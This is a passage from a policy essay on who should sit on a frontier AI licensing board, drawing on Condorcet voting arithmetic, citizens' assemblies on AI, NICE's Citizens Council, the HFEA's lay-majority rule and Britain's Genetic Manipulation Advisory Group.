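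This calculation assumes that lay members vote on a hunch. A lay member who listens to the experts, or defers to them on technical questions, does no such damage. The 55% figure is also an assumption, and how well non-specialists can learn to judge this kind of evidence is an empirical question.

The larger weakness is the assumption that members make their mistakes independently. If all seven experts rely on the same flawed test and so reach the same judgement, the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single expert. Real boards presumably fall between this case and full independence. If the experts followed a shared judgement on half the questions and judged independently on the rest, the majority would be right 88.3% of the time.

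Replacing some experts with lay members can make a board of like-minded experts more accurate, but only if the lay members are accurate enough themselves. Suppose four of the seven members are lay people who judge independently of the experts and of one another, while the remaining three experts still share one judgement. If each lay member is right 55% of the time, the board's accuracy falls slightly, from 80% to 78.5%. It rises above 80% only if each is right more than about 59% of the time, and at 65% the board reaches 82.4%, which is a small gain.

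Choosing a wider range of experts helps more. Suppose the seven fall into three schools of three, two and two members, and each school makes up its mind separately. Any two schools form a majority, so the board performs like three independent experts and gets back to 89.6%. This is a reason to appoint to an AI board, say, a designer of automated tests, a laboratory researcher, and someone who has studied how real attackers work, and to give them evidence from more than one evaluator. Seven Turing Award winners might be a poor choice by this standard if they all learned to judge models in the same way.

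This arithmetic doesn't apply to decisions about acceptable risk, because the theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. There is no correct answer to whether five expected deaths a year are acceptable in return for faster medical research. The theorem strongly supports expert votes on the measurements, but it doesn't support expert votes on how much danger other people should live with. Anyone who wants experts to keep all the votes therefore has to show that the public can decide how much risk is acceptable before the board meets.

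### How a citizens' assembly works, and what assemblies on AI have said

The most ambitious way for a board to consult the public is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who study a subject together and make recommendations. Organisers contact people at random. Anyone can refuse, so organisers usually select the final group from the volunteers to match the wider population in features such as age and sex. The members hear from specialists who disagree, discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator, and agree on a report. An open consultation, by contrast, mostly attracts people who already care about the subject or whose employers pay them to respond.

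Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in 2025. The federal statistical office gave the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over in the French-speaking region. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 randomly selected people took part and made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The centre also surveyed 734 residents beforehand.

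The European Commission has run a larger exercise, in which AI was one of several topics. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. In Britain, a national commission on AI in healthcare drew on public deliberative sessions run by the Health Foundation, a charity, and on evidence submitted by 760 people and institutions. MHRA (2026), the medicines regulator's own June account, reports strong support for monitoring AI tools after they enter use.

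The people who paid for or ran these exercises say they intend the results to influence policy. EPFL's centre intends its report as a "compass" for policymakers, the European Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, and the chair of the British commission promised that the evidence would "directly influence" his recommendations. None of these statements includes a measured effect on decisions.

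A general call for transparency would also give a licensing board little help in deciding whether one model's risk is acceptable. The British finding on continued monitoring is more useful, since a board can make monitoring a licence condition, but it came from a mixture of patients, health workers, companies and specialists, so nobody can credit it to ordinary citizens alone. To guide a licensing board, an assembly would need narrower questions, such as whether many deaths in one catastrophe are worse than the same number of separate deaths, or who gets the benefit of the doubt when an estimate is uncertain. Forty people with no training in AI could discuss either question over a weekend, and their answers would apply to every later model.

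They could not do the board's own work. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that an assembly can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility but is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes specialised knowledge and involves details that could be dangerous to share with a large group. The same applies to a test report that explains how a model helps design a pathogen. Assemblies would also be too slow. The European panel took three months, and Hassabis's body would have 30 days at most.

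The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society for the United Kingdom. The proposal came from 99 participants in a one-day event in March 2026, not from randomly chosen citizens. The participants came from government, the health service, finance and other sectors, according to the university's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*.

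### NICE's Citizens Council

The idea has been tried for longer in British medicine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. Its committees compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Under principles it published in 2008, NICE usually accepted a treatment that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and asked for extra reasons to accept one that cost between £20,000 and £30,000. Clinical trials and economic models supply the estimates, but they can't determine whether a year of life should count for more when the patient is dying.

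NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002 to help with questions like that. It had 30 members, more than an ordinary citizens' jury, because NICE's board wanted a better cross-section. The members broadly resembled the British population. *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016) describes how the Council worked when Haslam chaired NICE. A topic usually arose when one of NICE's committees couldn't settle a value judgement. The Council then met for two days, heard experts with different views, worked through exercises and discussed the question in public. Its report went out for public comment, and the NICE board decided what to do with it.

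The Council considered general questions, never a particular drug. In January 2008 NICE asked it whether committees should take the severity of a disease into account. NICE's *Health Innovation and Value* (2009) records another question, from May 2009, about which features of a medical innovation deserve extra credit. NICE wanted this second answer for a study of innovation that Sir Ian Kennedy was carrying out for it. NICE also used the Council's conclusions in *Social Value Judgements*, which set out the principles its committees were to follow. Supporters of an expert AI board have this arrangement in mind, in which the public considers a general question, the conclusion becomes a written principle, and specialists apply it case by case.

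It is hard to tell whether the Council changed which drugs patients got. A year after it discussed severity, NICE told its committees that they could sometimes approve life-extending treatments for dying patients above the usual cost limit. In effect the limit rose to about £50,000 per QALY for people expected to live less than two years, if the treatment gave them at least three more months. The timing suggests that the Council had some influence, but severity is not the same as closeness to death, and NICE's values also came from elsewhere. Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011), in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*, list government policy, research, public consultations and the experience of board and committee members as other sources, and say that the values were ultimately those the board endorsed. *Citizens at the centre*, a book about the Council,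 draws on 64 hours of recordings of its meetings, which can show a great deal about how the 30 members reached a conclusion but very little about what a committee did with it years later.

NICE is also an imperfect example of an expert board that consults citizens from outside. Shah and colleagues explain that it needed "stakeholders", a term they use to include doctors, patients and industry, as non-executive directors on its board and as members of its appraisal committees. Anything the Council achieved was therefore in an organisation that had already let some outsiders in.

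### Advice that a board can ignore

One objection to this model is that the board can listen to the public and then do what it likes. Fiorino criticized American agencies for hearing people's views without giving up any power, and the same criticism applies to an assembly that reports to a board of experts. If lay members had votes on the board, the experts would at least have to outvote them.

NICE kept making value judgements about whose life-years count for more, but explained them less in the public document that should have set them out. In January 2020 it replaced *Social Value Judgements* with a shorter statement of principles. Charlton (2021) compared the texts in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* and found that the share devoted to the grounds for decisions fell from 50% in the 2008 edition to 32%, while the share about procedure rose from 15% to 45%. NICE had meanwhile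 adopted firmer rules for particular groups of patients, but barely explained them in the new document. The draft briefly mentioned the rule on dying patients, but NICE removed the mention from the final version.

NICE continued to consult the public. In October and November 2021 it held workshops on health inequalities with 28 members of the public, and later used the findings. But NICE itself decided when to consult, what to ask and what to do with the answers.

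Supporters of outside channels reply that the law can make advice hard to ignore, above all by requiring a written answer. NICE's own principles included a duty to respond, under which it should consider comments on its draft guidance, answer them, and make changes where appropriate, while keeping its own judgement. Shah and colleagues place this duty within the bioethicist Norman Daniels's wider theory of "accountability for reasonableness". Under that theory, a public body that rations care must publish its decisions and reasons, give reasons relevant to the case, allow people to challenge and revise a decision, and have some way of enforcing these requirements.

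An AI licensing law could include these conditions almost unchanged. The board would have to accept or reject each of an assembly's recommendations by a fixed date and explain every rejection. It would also state in each licence the rule on acceptable risk that it had applied. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the board could withhold how a model helps with a pathogen and still publish how much extra risk it had accepted and for what benefit.

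A written answer may still not explain the decision. NICE regarded transparency as part of a fair procedure, but Charlton found that it fell short of its own standard. So the last of Daniels's conditions matters most, and somebody outside the board must be able to enforce the duty to answer. Anthropic's framework lets a developer challenge the agency's remedies through fast judicial review, but it describes no equivalent for a person who thinks the agency has let a dangerous model through. A court or legislative committee that could send back an unexplained decision would correct that imbalance.

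A legislature could go further and make the assembly's rules binding unless, for instance, five of the seven experts voted to depart from them and published their reasons. This would give the public more power than two lay seats out of seven could. Some supporters of expert boards would dislike letting the public do more than advise, but the experts would still make every judgement about an individual model.

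The weakest point of this view is that even binding rules leave gaps. Shah and colleagues describe NICE's approach as partly "casuistical", meaning that its committees reasoned from the circumstances of each case and built up a record of precedents, because general principles didn't settle everything. Frontier models will present cases that no assembly considered. A model might be dangerous only in combination with a rival's product, or carry a small risk of a kind that nobody had thought to rank. The board could refer the matter to the next assembly, much as NICE's committees sent their hard questions to the Council. But the first developer to submit such a model would expect an answer within weeks, so the experts would have to make the value judgments themselves.

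## The case for a lay majority and a lay chair

A licensing board will have to make some value judgements, however carefully the public writes its rules beforehand. Supporters of a lay majority don't want people from the regulated field to make them. Britain has run a licensing body on this principle since 1991. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, and by law its chair, deputy chair and most of its other members come from outside medicine and embryo research. Scientists advise the Authority, which makes the final decisions on policy.

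### What the Warnock Committee argued

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which means fertilising an egg outside the body, was born in July 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. The Department of Health and Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists 16 members. Six were doctors, and one, Anne McLaren, ran a research unit on mammalian development. The other nine were Warnock, a theologian, two social workers, three lawyers, the director of a trust in Devon and the head of a Welsh health authority.

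The report begins by explaining why weighing a procedure's future benefits against its harms, as a strict utilitarian would, couldn't settle whether anyone should carry it out. Even if the sum were correct, the committee argued, moral questions also involve strong feelings about the act itself. The people who sent in evidence generally wanted some limits but disagreed about where they should be. The committee saw the choice as one about what kind of society people could "praise and admire", and knowing how an embryo develops gives nobody special authority on that.

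The committee's best-known limit allowed research on embryos only under licence, and only until the 14th day after fertilisation. Biologists could say that the primitive streak, the first trace of the body's axis, appears at about that time and that the embryo rarely splits into twins afterwards, but no experiment could show that research should stop then rather than at day 7 or day 28. In *Meeting Mary Warnock*, an interview by the fertility and genetics charity Progress Educational Trust, Warnock named the 14-day rule and the creation of the HFEA as the two best things the committee did.

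She expected lay members to do more than report their first reactions. Her foreword records that every member's feelings changed as they studied the evidence. They still didn't all agree, and published three dissents, one on surrogacy and two on embryo research.

The committee wanted a lay chair for the new licensing body. According to the government's summary of the report in Parliament (Hansard, 1984), it also envisaged "substantial lay representation". Its stated reason was public confidence. *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose*, a critical essay from Progress Educational Trust, quotes the committee's view that people would not believe the body was free of "sectional interests" unless its membership was wide-ranging. In Fiorino's terms, this is an instrumental reason. A speaker in a House of Lords debate that October (Hansard, 1984) came closer to a normative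 reason, saying that the issues were so wide that society as a whole should scrutinise them.

A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why doctors and embryologists, who are also members of society, can't vote on moral questions as citizens. I think the best answer is about who enters the field.

Someone who has spent twenty years working with embryos has almost certainly decided already that such work is acceptable, and her career depends on other people agreeing. If people like her hold most of the votes, the board will tend to answer the moral question as the field has, even if everyone acts in good faith. The argument needs some adjustment for AI, because many AI researchers think their own field is extremely dangerous. An expert AI board might lean towards approval or refusal depending on which researchers the government picked, and either way the public would have to live with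 one side's view in a dispute among specialists.

### The membership rule

Parliament wrote the rule into *Schedule 1 The Authority*, part of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. It bars these people from serving as chair or deputy chair:

- anyone who is or has been a registered doctor
- anyone who is or has been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body
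- anyone who is or has been directly concerned with commissioning or funding research of that kind, or who has actively taken part in a decision to do so

Among the other members, "at least one-third but fewer than half" must come from these groups. At least one must be a doctor, and at least one must have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos. If there are *n* members besides the chair and deputy, the number of professionals *e* has to satisfy

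$$\frac{n}{3} \le e < \frac{n}{2}$$

| Size of board | Members besides chair and deputy | Professionals | Lay members, including chair and deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 or 5 | 9 or 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 to 8 | 12 to 14 |

Since the chair and deputy are also lay, lay members always outnumber professionals by at least three. A seven-member AI board under this rule would have exactly two experts. California's draft commission of July 2026 also had seven seats and guaranteed none of them to a lay member.

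The lower limit matters too, because it stops a minister from appointing a board on which nobody understands the science. Warnock's own committee had roughly the same balance: seven of the 15 members besides Warnock were doctors or embryologists. When Parliament overhauled the Act in 2008, it left the required proportions alone. The eligibility changes described in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) concern bankruptcy and criminal convictions.

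Because of the words "or has been", a retired embryologist cannot be chair, and the government applies the same test to the ordinary lay seats. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority information pack for applicants* says that anyone who would count as a professional cannot apply for a lay post. But "lay" here means only that a person comes from outside this field. A nurse on a general hospital ward, a patient who has had IVF and a geneticist who has never handled an embryo all qualify. Under a separate rule on conflicts of interest, a member with an interest in a licence must declare it and normally stay out of the decision. If she takes part anyway, the decision has no effect.

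Parliament set a looser rule for the Human Tissue Authority, which oversees organ donation and the storage of human tissue. Under *Schedule 2 The Human Tissue Authority*, as enacted in 2004, at least half the members must never have had a professional interest in the activities the authority regulates. This allows an even split between lay and professional members, which the HFEA's rule does not.

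### Who does the work

A laboratory that wants to start research on embryos deals first with the HFEA's inspectors, who are employees and must have suitable training and experience under the Act. They write a recommendation, the laboratory gets a chance to comment on it, and the papers go to a Licence Committee of up to seven people about a week before it meets. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), in force since 1 June, require the committee to decide whether the use of embryos is "necessary" for the research, and whether the research is "necessary or desirable" for one of the purposes Parliament has listed. They don't allow anyone present to abstain, and if the vote is tied, the laboratory doesn't get its licence.

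A lawyer attends every meeting of the HFEA's committee, and the chair can bring in a scientist or a doctor. These advisers have no vote, but they must speak up if the committee seems about to make an error. If the committee rejects their advice, it must write down its reasons and send them to the applicant. This duty is similar to one proposed by supporters of an expert board, under which experts would have to answer the public's recommendations in writing.

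With advice like this, lay members need not lower the board's accuracy as Condorcet's theorem predicts weaker judges would. A later section discusses the harder question of whether they can tell when an adviser is wrong.

Another committee follows scientific developments and advises on whether new techniques are safe and effective. It has at least three members of the Authority, one of whom must have clinical or scientific expertise, and up to 11 outside experts who cannot vote. The full Authority sets the general policies and the code of practice itself, and it usually meets in public.

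The lay majority is weaker below the level of the full Authority. A panel of three employees handles most licence renewals and other routine matters, and staff who aren't sure where to send a case are supposed to send it to that panel. Many licences therefore never come before a lay member. The Licence Committee can decide with three people present, and the standing orders set no lay quota for it, so two doctors could outvote one lay member. The standing orders provide a check only for the full Authority, where the chair may refuse to let a vote go ahead if professionals make up most of a quorum.

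The Authority's minutes show what it decided, but they don't usually record who made which point or how each person voted. A reader usually can't tell whether a lay member persuaded the doctors to accept a stricter condition, or the reverse.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, an embryologist takes a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and replaces its main genetic material with the mother's. The transfer can take place before fertilisation (maternal spindle transfer) or just after it (pronuclear transfer). The child has a small amount of DNA from the donor, and a daughter can pass it on.

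The British law of 1990 did not allow mitochondrial donation in treatment. In 2011, at the government's request, the HFEA set up a panel of scientists to review the techniques. The panel reported that year and again in 2013 and 2014. It found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for more experiments. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to permit them to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and the House of Lords agreed by 280 to 48. The panel's fourth review, in late 2016, recommended cautious use for patients at high risk who had no acceptable alternative. The HFEA agreed that December, and in March 2017 a clinic in Newcastle received the first licence.

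Even a licensed clinic needs the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee to authorise mitochondrial donation for each named patient. The committee usually meets monthly, with up to five members drawn from a pool of up to ten. It decides by simple majority, normally with a lawyer and a specialist adviser present. It approved the first patients in 2018. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight children had been born to seven women, with the faulty DNA either undetectable or at levels unlikely to cause disease.

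| Question | Who answered it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do the techniques work, and what could go wrong? | The expert panel | 2011 to 2016 |
| Should the law allow them, and for which diseases? | Parliament | February 2015 |
| Is the evidence good enough to begin? | The full Authority, on the panel's advice | December 2016 |
| Is this clinic fit to offer the treatment? | The Licence Committee | March 2017 |
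| Is this woman's risk serious enough? | The Statutory Approvals Committee | From 2018 |

The experts determined how well the techniques worked in the laboratory and described the remaining uncertainties, above all the risk that a few faulty mitochondria would be carried over with the mother's genetic material and then multiply. The lay-led Authority decided whether anyone should have a child by this method despite that uncertainty. This was a judgement about acceptable risk, much like deciding whether to release a model when its testers can't rule out a rare but serious failure.

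The division was less clear than the table suggests, because by recommending "cautious" use the panel had already given its opinion on how much risk was acceptable, and the Authority followed it. An Authority made up entirely of embryologists might well have made the same decision, so the case isn't evidence that lay members improved the outcome. It is better evidence against the fear that a lay majority will panic and block a new technology, since this lay majority approved the alteration of DNA that future generations can inherit, two years after 128 MPs had voted against allowing it. Eight births are too few, and the children too young, to show whether the decision was right.

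### Objections to the HFEA

In 2005 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said it shared "widespread concerns" about HFEA members' knowledge of science and medicine. It still wanted to keep the lay majority, because it believed that ultimate authority on issues of public concern should lie outside the scientific and medical professions. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Report from the House of Commons* agreed, and pointed out that the HFEA could call on outside experts and co-opt them onto its specialist committees. A body that relies on outside experts still needs somebody who can tell when to consult them, which is one purpose of requiring a third of the ordinary members to be professionals.

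The lay members are also unrepresentative of the public. Past chairs include Ruth Deech, a lawyer who ran an Oxford college, and Lisa Jardine, a historian and professor. Warnock ran a Cambridge college, and her lay colleagues included a senior barrister and a professor of theology. People like these may have more in common with a consultant obstetrician than with most patients, but they are used to reading long documents and are unlikely to defer to a doctor simply because he is a doctor. Senior people from other professions are enough if a lay majority is meant to stop one profession from judging its own work, but not if it is meant to bring in the views of ordinary citizens, which a citizens' assembly would do better.

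The Secretary of State appoints every member for up to three years at a time and can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the government. The law stops ministers from filling the board with doctors, and lets them remove a member only for long absence or for being unable or unfit to do the job. But nothing in the Schedule prevents ministers from choosing lay people who already agree with government policy.

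Opponents of embryo research make this complaint. The essay from the Progress Educational Trust argues that the HFEA had systematically left out people who wanted more protection for embryos, and that it had never ultimately refused a licence. The health secretary attributed this to the HFEA working closely with research teams as they developed their projects, which the essay takes as a further sign that it wasn't independent. A record without refusals could mean that the HFEA approved everything, or that researchers rewrote or withdrew weak applications before a final decision. The conditions the HFEA attached to licences and the changes it obtained would be better evidence.

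The Commons committee had some sympathy with the opponents. The government replied that the law didn't bar opponents from membership, but that anyone who refused every licence on principle would be frustrating the intentions of Parliament. The government's position seems right for a body that applies limits set by others. It would have been wrong for Warnock's committee, which had to propose the limits and included members who dissented on embryo research. A new AI authority might have to both propose limits and apply them.

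The most serious doubt about the HFEA as a precedent is that a lay majority might have little to decide if Parliament had already settled the moral questions. The government and the Commons committee agreed that the HFEA's role in embryo research was only to consider whether applications conformed to Parliament's wishes. But Parliament's wording requires judgments that no test can make. Before authorising embryo testing for a genetic condition, an HFEA committee must be satisfied that there is a "significant" risk of a "serious" illness or disability, and must explain why the condition is serious. Geneticists can say how likely deafness is in a particular child, but not whether deafness is serious enough to justify choosing one embryo over another.

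Before its 2005 reply, the government announced a plan to merge the HFEA with the Human Tissue Authority, but it later dropped the plan. The HFEA's standing orders, amended in March and May 2026, still define a lay member as the Act does and protect the lay majority in meetings of the full Authority.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Verity Harding, a former adviser to a British deputy prime minister who later worked in the AI industry, is the best-known writer to recommend this history to people working on AI. Her *AI Needs You* draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet. Its premise, according to Williams's *Book Review*, is that people and political processes should regulate AI. Harding argues that the Warnock Committee's clear rules encouraged investment in British biology instead of driving it away. This supports setting clear limits, but it would apply whoever sat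 on the board. Emma Cave, a legal scholar at Durham University, also treats Warnock's report as a model for other "ethically charged scientific developments", though she doesn't single out AI.

The separation of advice from votes carries over to AI most easily. An AI authority could have inspectors who run model evaluations, a scientific committee that reports on new capabilities, and a mostly lay board that decides how much risk to accept. The membership rule would need more work, because few people have ever taken part in keeping a human embryo in a laboratory, whereas millions of programmers have built something with AI. A workable version might bar from the chair anyone who has developed frontier models, or who has managed or invested in a company that develops them. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to bar university researchers who have only studied such models from outside.

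Speed is a problem for some kinds of decision. Mitochondrial donation took fourteen years to get from the first expert review to the report of the births, mostly because of laboratory work, legislation and treatment. An AI developer may release several generations of models in a fraction of that time. Once the policy exists, though, the HFEA's committees decide individual cases from written papers at regular meetings, and a lay-led AI committee could plausibly do the same within the 30 days that Hassabis proposes, provided the evaluators had finished. It would be harder to decide quickly about a capability that nobody had considered before. In an emergency, the HFEA's chair and chief executive can use the full Authority's powers, after trying to find out what the members think. An AI authority might face emergencies much more often, and each time one lay chair and one official would act in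 place of the lay majority.

The lack of a statute is a deeper difference. Parliament set the 14-day limit a quarter of a century before any laboratory came close to keeping an embryo alive that long, in 2016, so until then the rule restricted almost no research. The limit is also easy to check, because a day is the same length in every laboratory and every year. A limit on the computing power used to train a model can be just as precise, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit permits more dangerous models over time.

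For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Parliament leave thresholds and evaluation metrics largely to a competent authority. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) likewise wants independent institutions with statutory backing and enough flexibility to last. But setting a licensing threshold partly means deciding how much danger is tolerable. If Parliament delegates that decision, the authority makes choices that the HFEA has never had to make, so its membership matters more. That strengthens the case for a lay majority, since a board of specialists would otherwise set the limits for everyone. Critics could still fairly object that nobody elected the lay members. A legislature could partly meet that objection by setting a few limits itself, even crude ones, and requiring the authority to return to it before relaxing them.

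The campaign group ControlAI has proposed limits of this kind in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which would turn Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, into a regulator. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, with separate licences for large data centres and for applications built on licensed models. The plan would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that escapes its designated environment, and AI that improves other AI. These bans are meant to work as the 14-day rule does, but they would be harder to enforce than a count of days, because specialists disagree about how to measure general intelligence. Developers also already use AI models to help build new ones, so the ban on AI that improves other AI would come after the practice had begun.

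ControlAI's structure resembles the HFEA's. An AI Security Board would define the thresholds for licensing and could order a developer to shut down a model, and a separate Scientific Advisory Group would advise the board. A version for use in any country, also titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, calls the first body an AI Safety Board and gives it the same powers. Neither document reserves a lay seat, requires a lay chair or says who would appoint the members. Because the scientists have their own group, the board could be lay-led, but under either text a government could also fill it with AI researchers.

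## The case for seats held by affected groups

A lay majority stops one profession from judging its own work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone on the board knows what a decision will do to the people it affects. Supporters of representative seats want those people to have their own votes. Unlike a lay member, who is supposed to judge on behalf of everyone, a representative brings a group's knowledge and interests to the board, and the group expects her to argue for them.

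Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A representative of hospital IT staff might tell the board that her members need six weeks to repair their systems before the release. A judge in a lay seat probably wouldn't know that. But he can consider whether the delay is worth it for everyone else, whereas her members expect her to say that it is.

The two roles need different rules. An HFEA member with an interest in a licence normally has to stay out of the decision. A representative holds her seat because of her group's interest, so the same rule could remove her from the cases her group cares about most. The law also has to specify how closely her group can bind her. A delegate votes as the group instructs and must consult it when something new comes up. A trustee uses her own judgement about what is good for the group, so she can change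 her mind during a meeting.

### Reserved seats on an American AI body

Hassabis planned a standards body paid for mostly by industry. Responding in the summer of 2026 in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) proposed reserving seats on it for allied governments and public interest organisations. They also wanted protected funding for assessments of a model's effects on rights such as privacy. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, NIST, and Kat Duffy works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations.

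Their main reason is that a certificate is worth little if nobody else accepts it. They expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies judge international standards. They also think the American public wouldn't trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. American developers would then hold a certificate that barely helped them compete abroad against cheaper rivals.

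This is mostly an instrumental reason in Fiorino's sense, and the article gives no example of reserved seats having this effect elsewhere. The point about jobs and privacy is partly substantive, though, because a privacy organisation with a seat might get the body to run a test it would otherwise skip. Nguyen gave a better example on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). He said that the people who defend computer systems had little say while developers were building models that can hack, and then had to deal with the consequences. These defenders know things that neither a developer nor a randomly chosen citizen is likely to know.

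Nguyen and colleagues don't expect seats to achieve much by themselves, and write that board composition alone has never delivered independence. They also want to separate the funding. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations.

The three disagree slightly about timing. In their article, they call for allied governments to be included "now, not later". Duffy repeated this in the podcast, but Nguyen said the make-up of the board could wait until funding, talent and access to models were settled. The drawback of waiting is that the body might choose its tests, and therefore which harms count, before the representatives arrive.

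Brookings wants civil society to help write rules for how AI companies behave as well as how their models work. One rule might require a company that controls models and computing power to give independent software developers access to them. Industry and civil society would draft the standards together under government oversight. Brookings doesn't propose reserved seats on a board, so a consumer group might attend every meeting without having a vote.

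### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

In 1976 Britain gave affected groups seats on a body overseeing a new technology. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, so some feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes could infect laboratory workers. In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues called for a pause while scientists studied the risks.

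The British government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which first met in December 1976. Laboratories sent it their proposed experiments, and it advised them which of four levels of containment to use. By mid-February 1978, 27 centres had voluntarily submitted 102 proposals. From August 1978 the law required laboratories to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, a government inspectorate that could take laboratories to court. GMAG itself had no power to license or forbid anything.

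The US National Institutes of Health created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, and all its members were scientists until 1978.

| | GMAG, 1976 | RAC, after 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 19 | 25 |
| Scientists and doctors | 8 | About two-thirds |
| Other members | 4 trade unionists, 4 for the public interest, 2 from management, and the chairman | About one-third, with knowledge of fields such as law, public health and public attitudes |
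| Main task | Advising on individual experiments | Advising on national guidelines |
| Meetings | Mostly secret | Open to the public |

The British numbers come from *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984). *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) gives the same figures, except that Huzair counts a representative of university heads where Russell counts the chairman.

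ASTMS, a union of scientific and technical staff, had lobbied both for the committee and for union seats on it. The union was more used to going to court after accidents and saw a chance to prevent them.

The union members' main dispute on GMAG was about secrecy. Companies feared they would lose a patent or reveal their plans to a rival if they showed GMAG an experiment, because the management and union members might have links with other firms. The union members refused any secrecy agreement that could compromise their duty to the workers they represented. In December 1977 GMAG adopted a trial procedure that let members see commercially sensitive proposals only if they had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration. Hansard (1978) records that the union members abstained from the vote and had not signed by 20 January. By 16 February three of the four had signed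 and were discussing confidential cases, according to Hansard's *genetic manipulation*.

Industry had a large part in designing the procedure. Shirley Williams, the education secretary, told Parliament that ten of the confidentiality subcommittee's 13 members, not counting its chairman, worked for drug and chemical companies (Hansard, *genetic engineering and manipulation*). She later defended the compromise to a parliamentary committee as probably the furthest any country had gone in regulating private research in such an advanced field. Her claim had some support, because the American guidelines bound only federally funded research. The committee nevertheless concluded that GMAG had "apparently first and second class members".

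An AI board would face a worse version of the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues want to divide test results into public ratings, findings confidential to the laboratory, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A consumer representative without security clearance would have to vote knowing only the public ratings. If she got clearance, she couldn't tell her organisation what she had read, so it could hardly instruct her how to vote.

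The chairman also affected how far the union members could act as delegates. The first, Gordon Wolstenholme, tended to wait while they consulted their unions. William Henderson, who took over in January 1979, promised scientists fewer delays and, by Huzair's account, refused to allow time for these consultations. The four seats remained, but their holders now had to act more like trustees. By March, GMAG had relaxed its controls, and its criteria were close to the American ones.

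Some of the best evidence for union seats comes from a British committee without union members. In February 1976 the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, made up of experts, sent an inspector to a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing facilities. Russell recounts that the inspector overlooked this because he treated the virologist in charge as a colleague and trusted his reputation. In 1978 smallpox killed a photographer who worked at the university. An official report criticised the inspection, but the details became public only when the union ASTMS published its copy. The committee later took on trade union members. A trade unionist on the committee in 1976 might not have prevented the death, since she might never have seen inside the laboratory. But the union represented people who faced the danger, so it had a strong reason to publish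 a report that the authorities had kept confidential.

People who dealt with GMAG disagreed about how well it worked. After a year of the secrecy procedure, GMAG called the arrangement "not ideal" but said industry had shown reasonable goodwill. The drug companies' trade association wanted a new body under the safety inspectorate to take over GMAG's technical work, though it acknowledged that GMAG answered quickly. The scientist Robert Pritchard said in 1979 that GMAG reached its decisions with "all the openness of a papal enclave". Russell thought it "quite successful" and more legitimate than its American counterpart. The model didn't spread to every field. When an MP asked for employers and unions to have seats on the pesticides committee too, a minister said there were no plans to change it, according to Hansard's *advisory committee on pesticides*.

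The government abolished the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in 1984. The minister said in Hansard (*genetic manipulation advisory group*) that by then experts increasingly agreed the hazards were real but smaller than people had feared.

### The American committee after 1978

Pressure to widen the RAC came partly from scientists. At a public hearing in 1976, the biologist Roy Curtiss said that people who did recombinant DNA experiments might seem to have a vested interest in the rules. He suggested that NIH also take advice from civic groups. Other critics at the hearing wanted more public representation, or worried that private research would escape the guidelines. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, NIH then published guidelines that broadly followed its scientific experts' recommendations.

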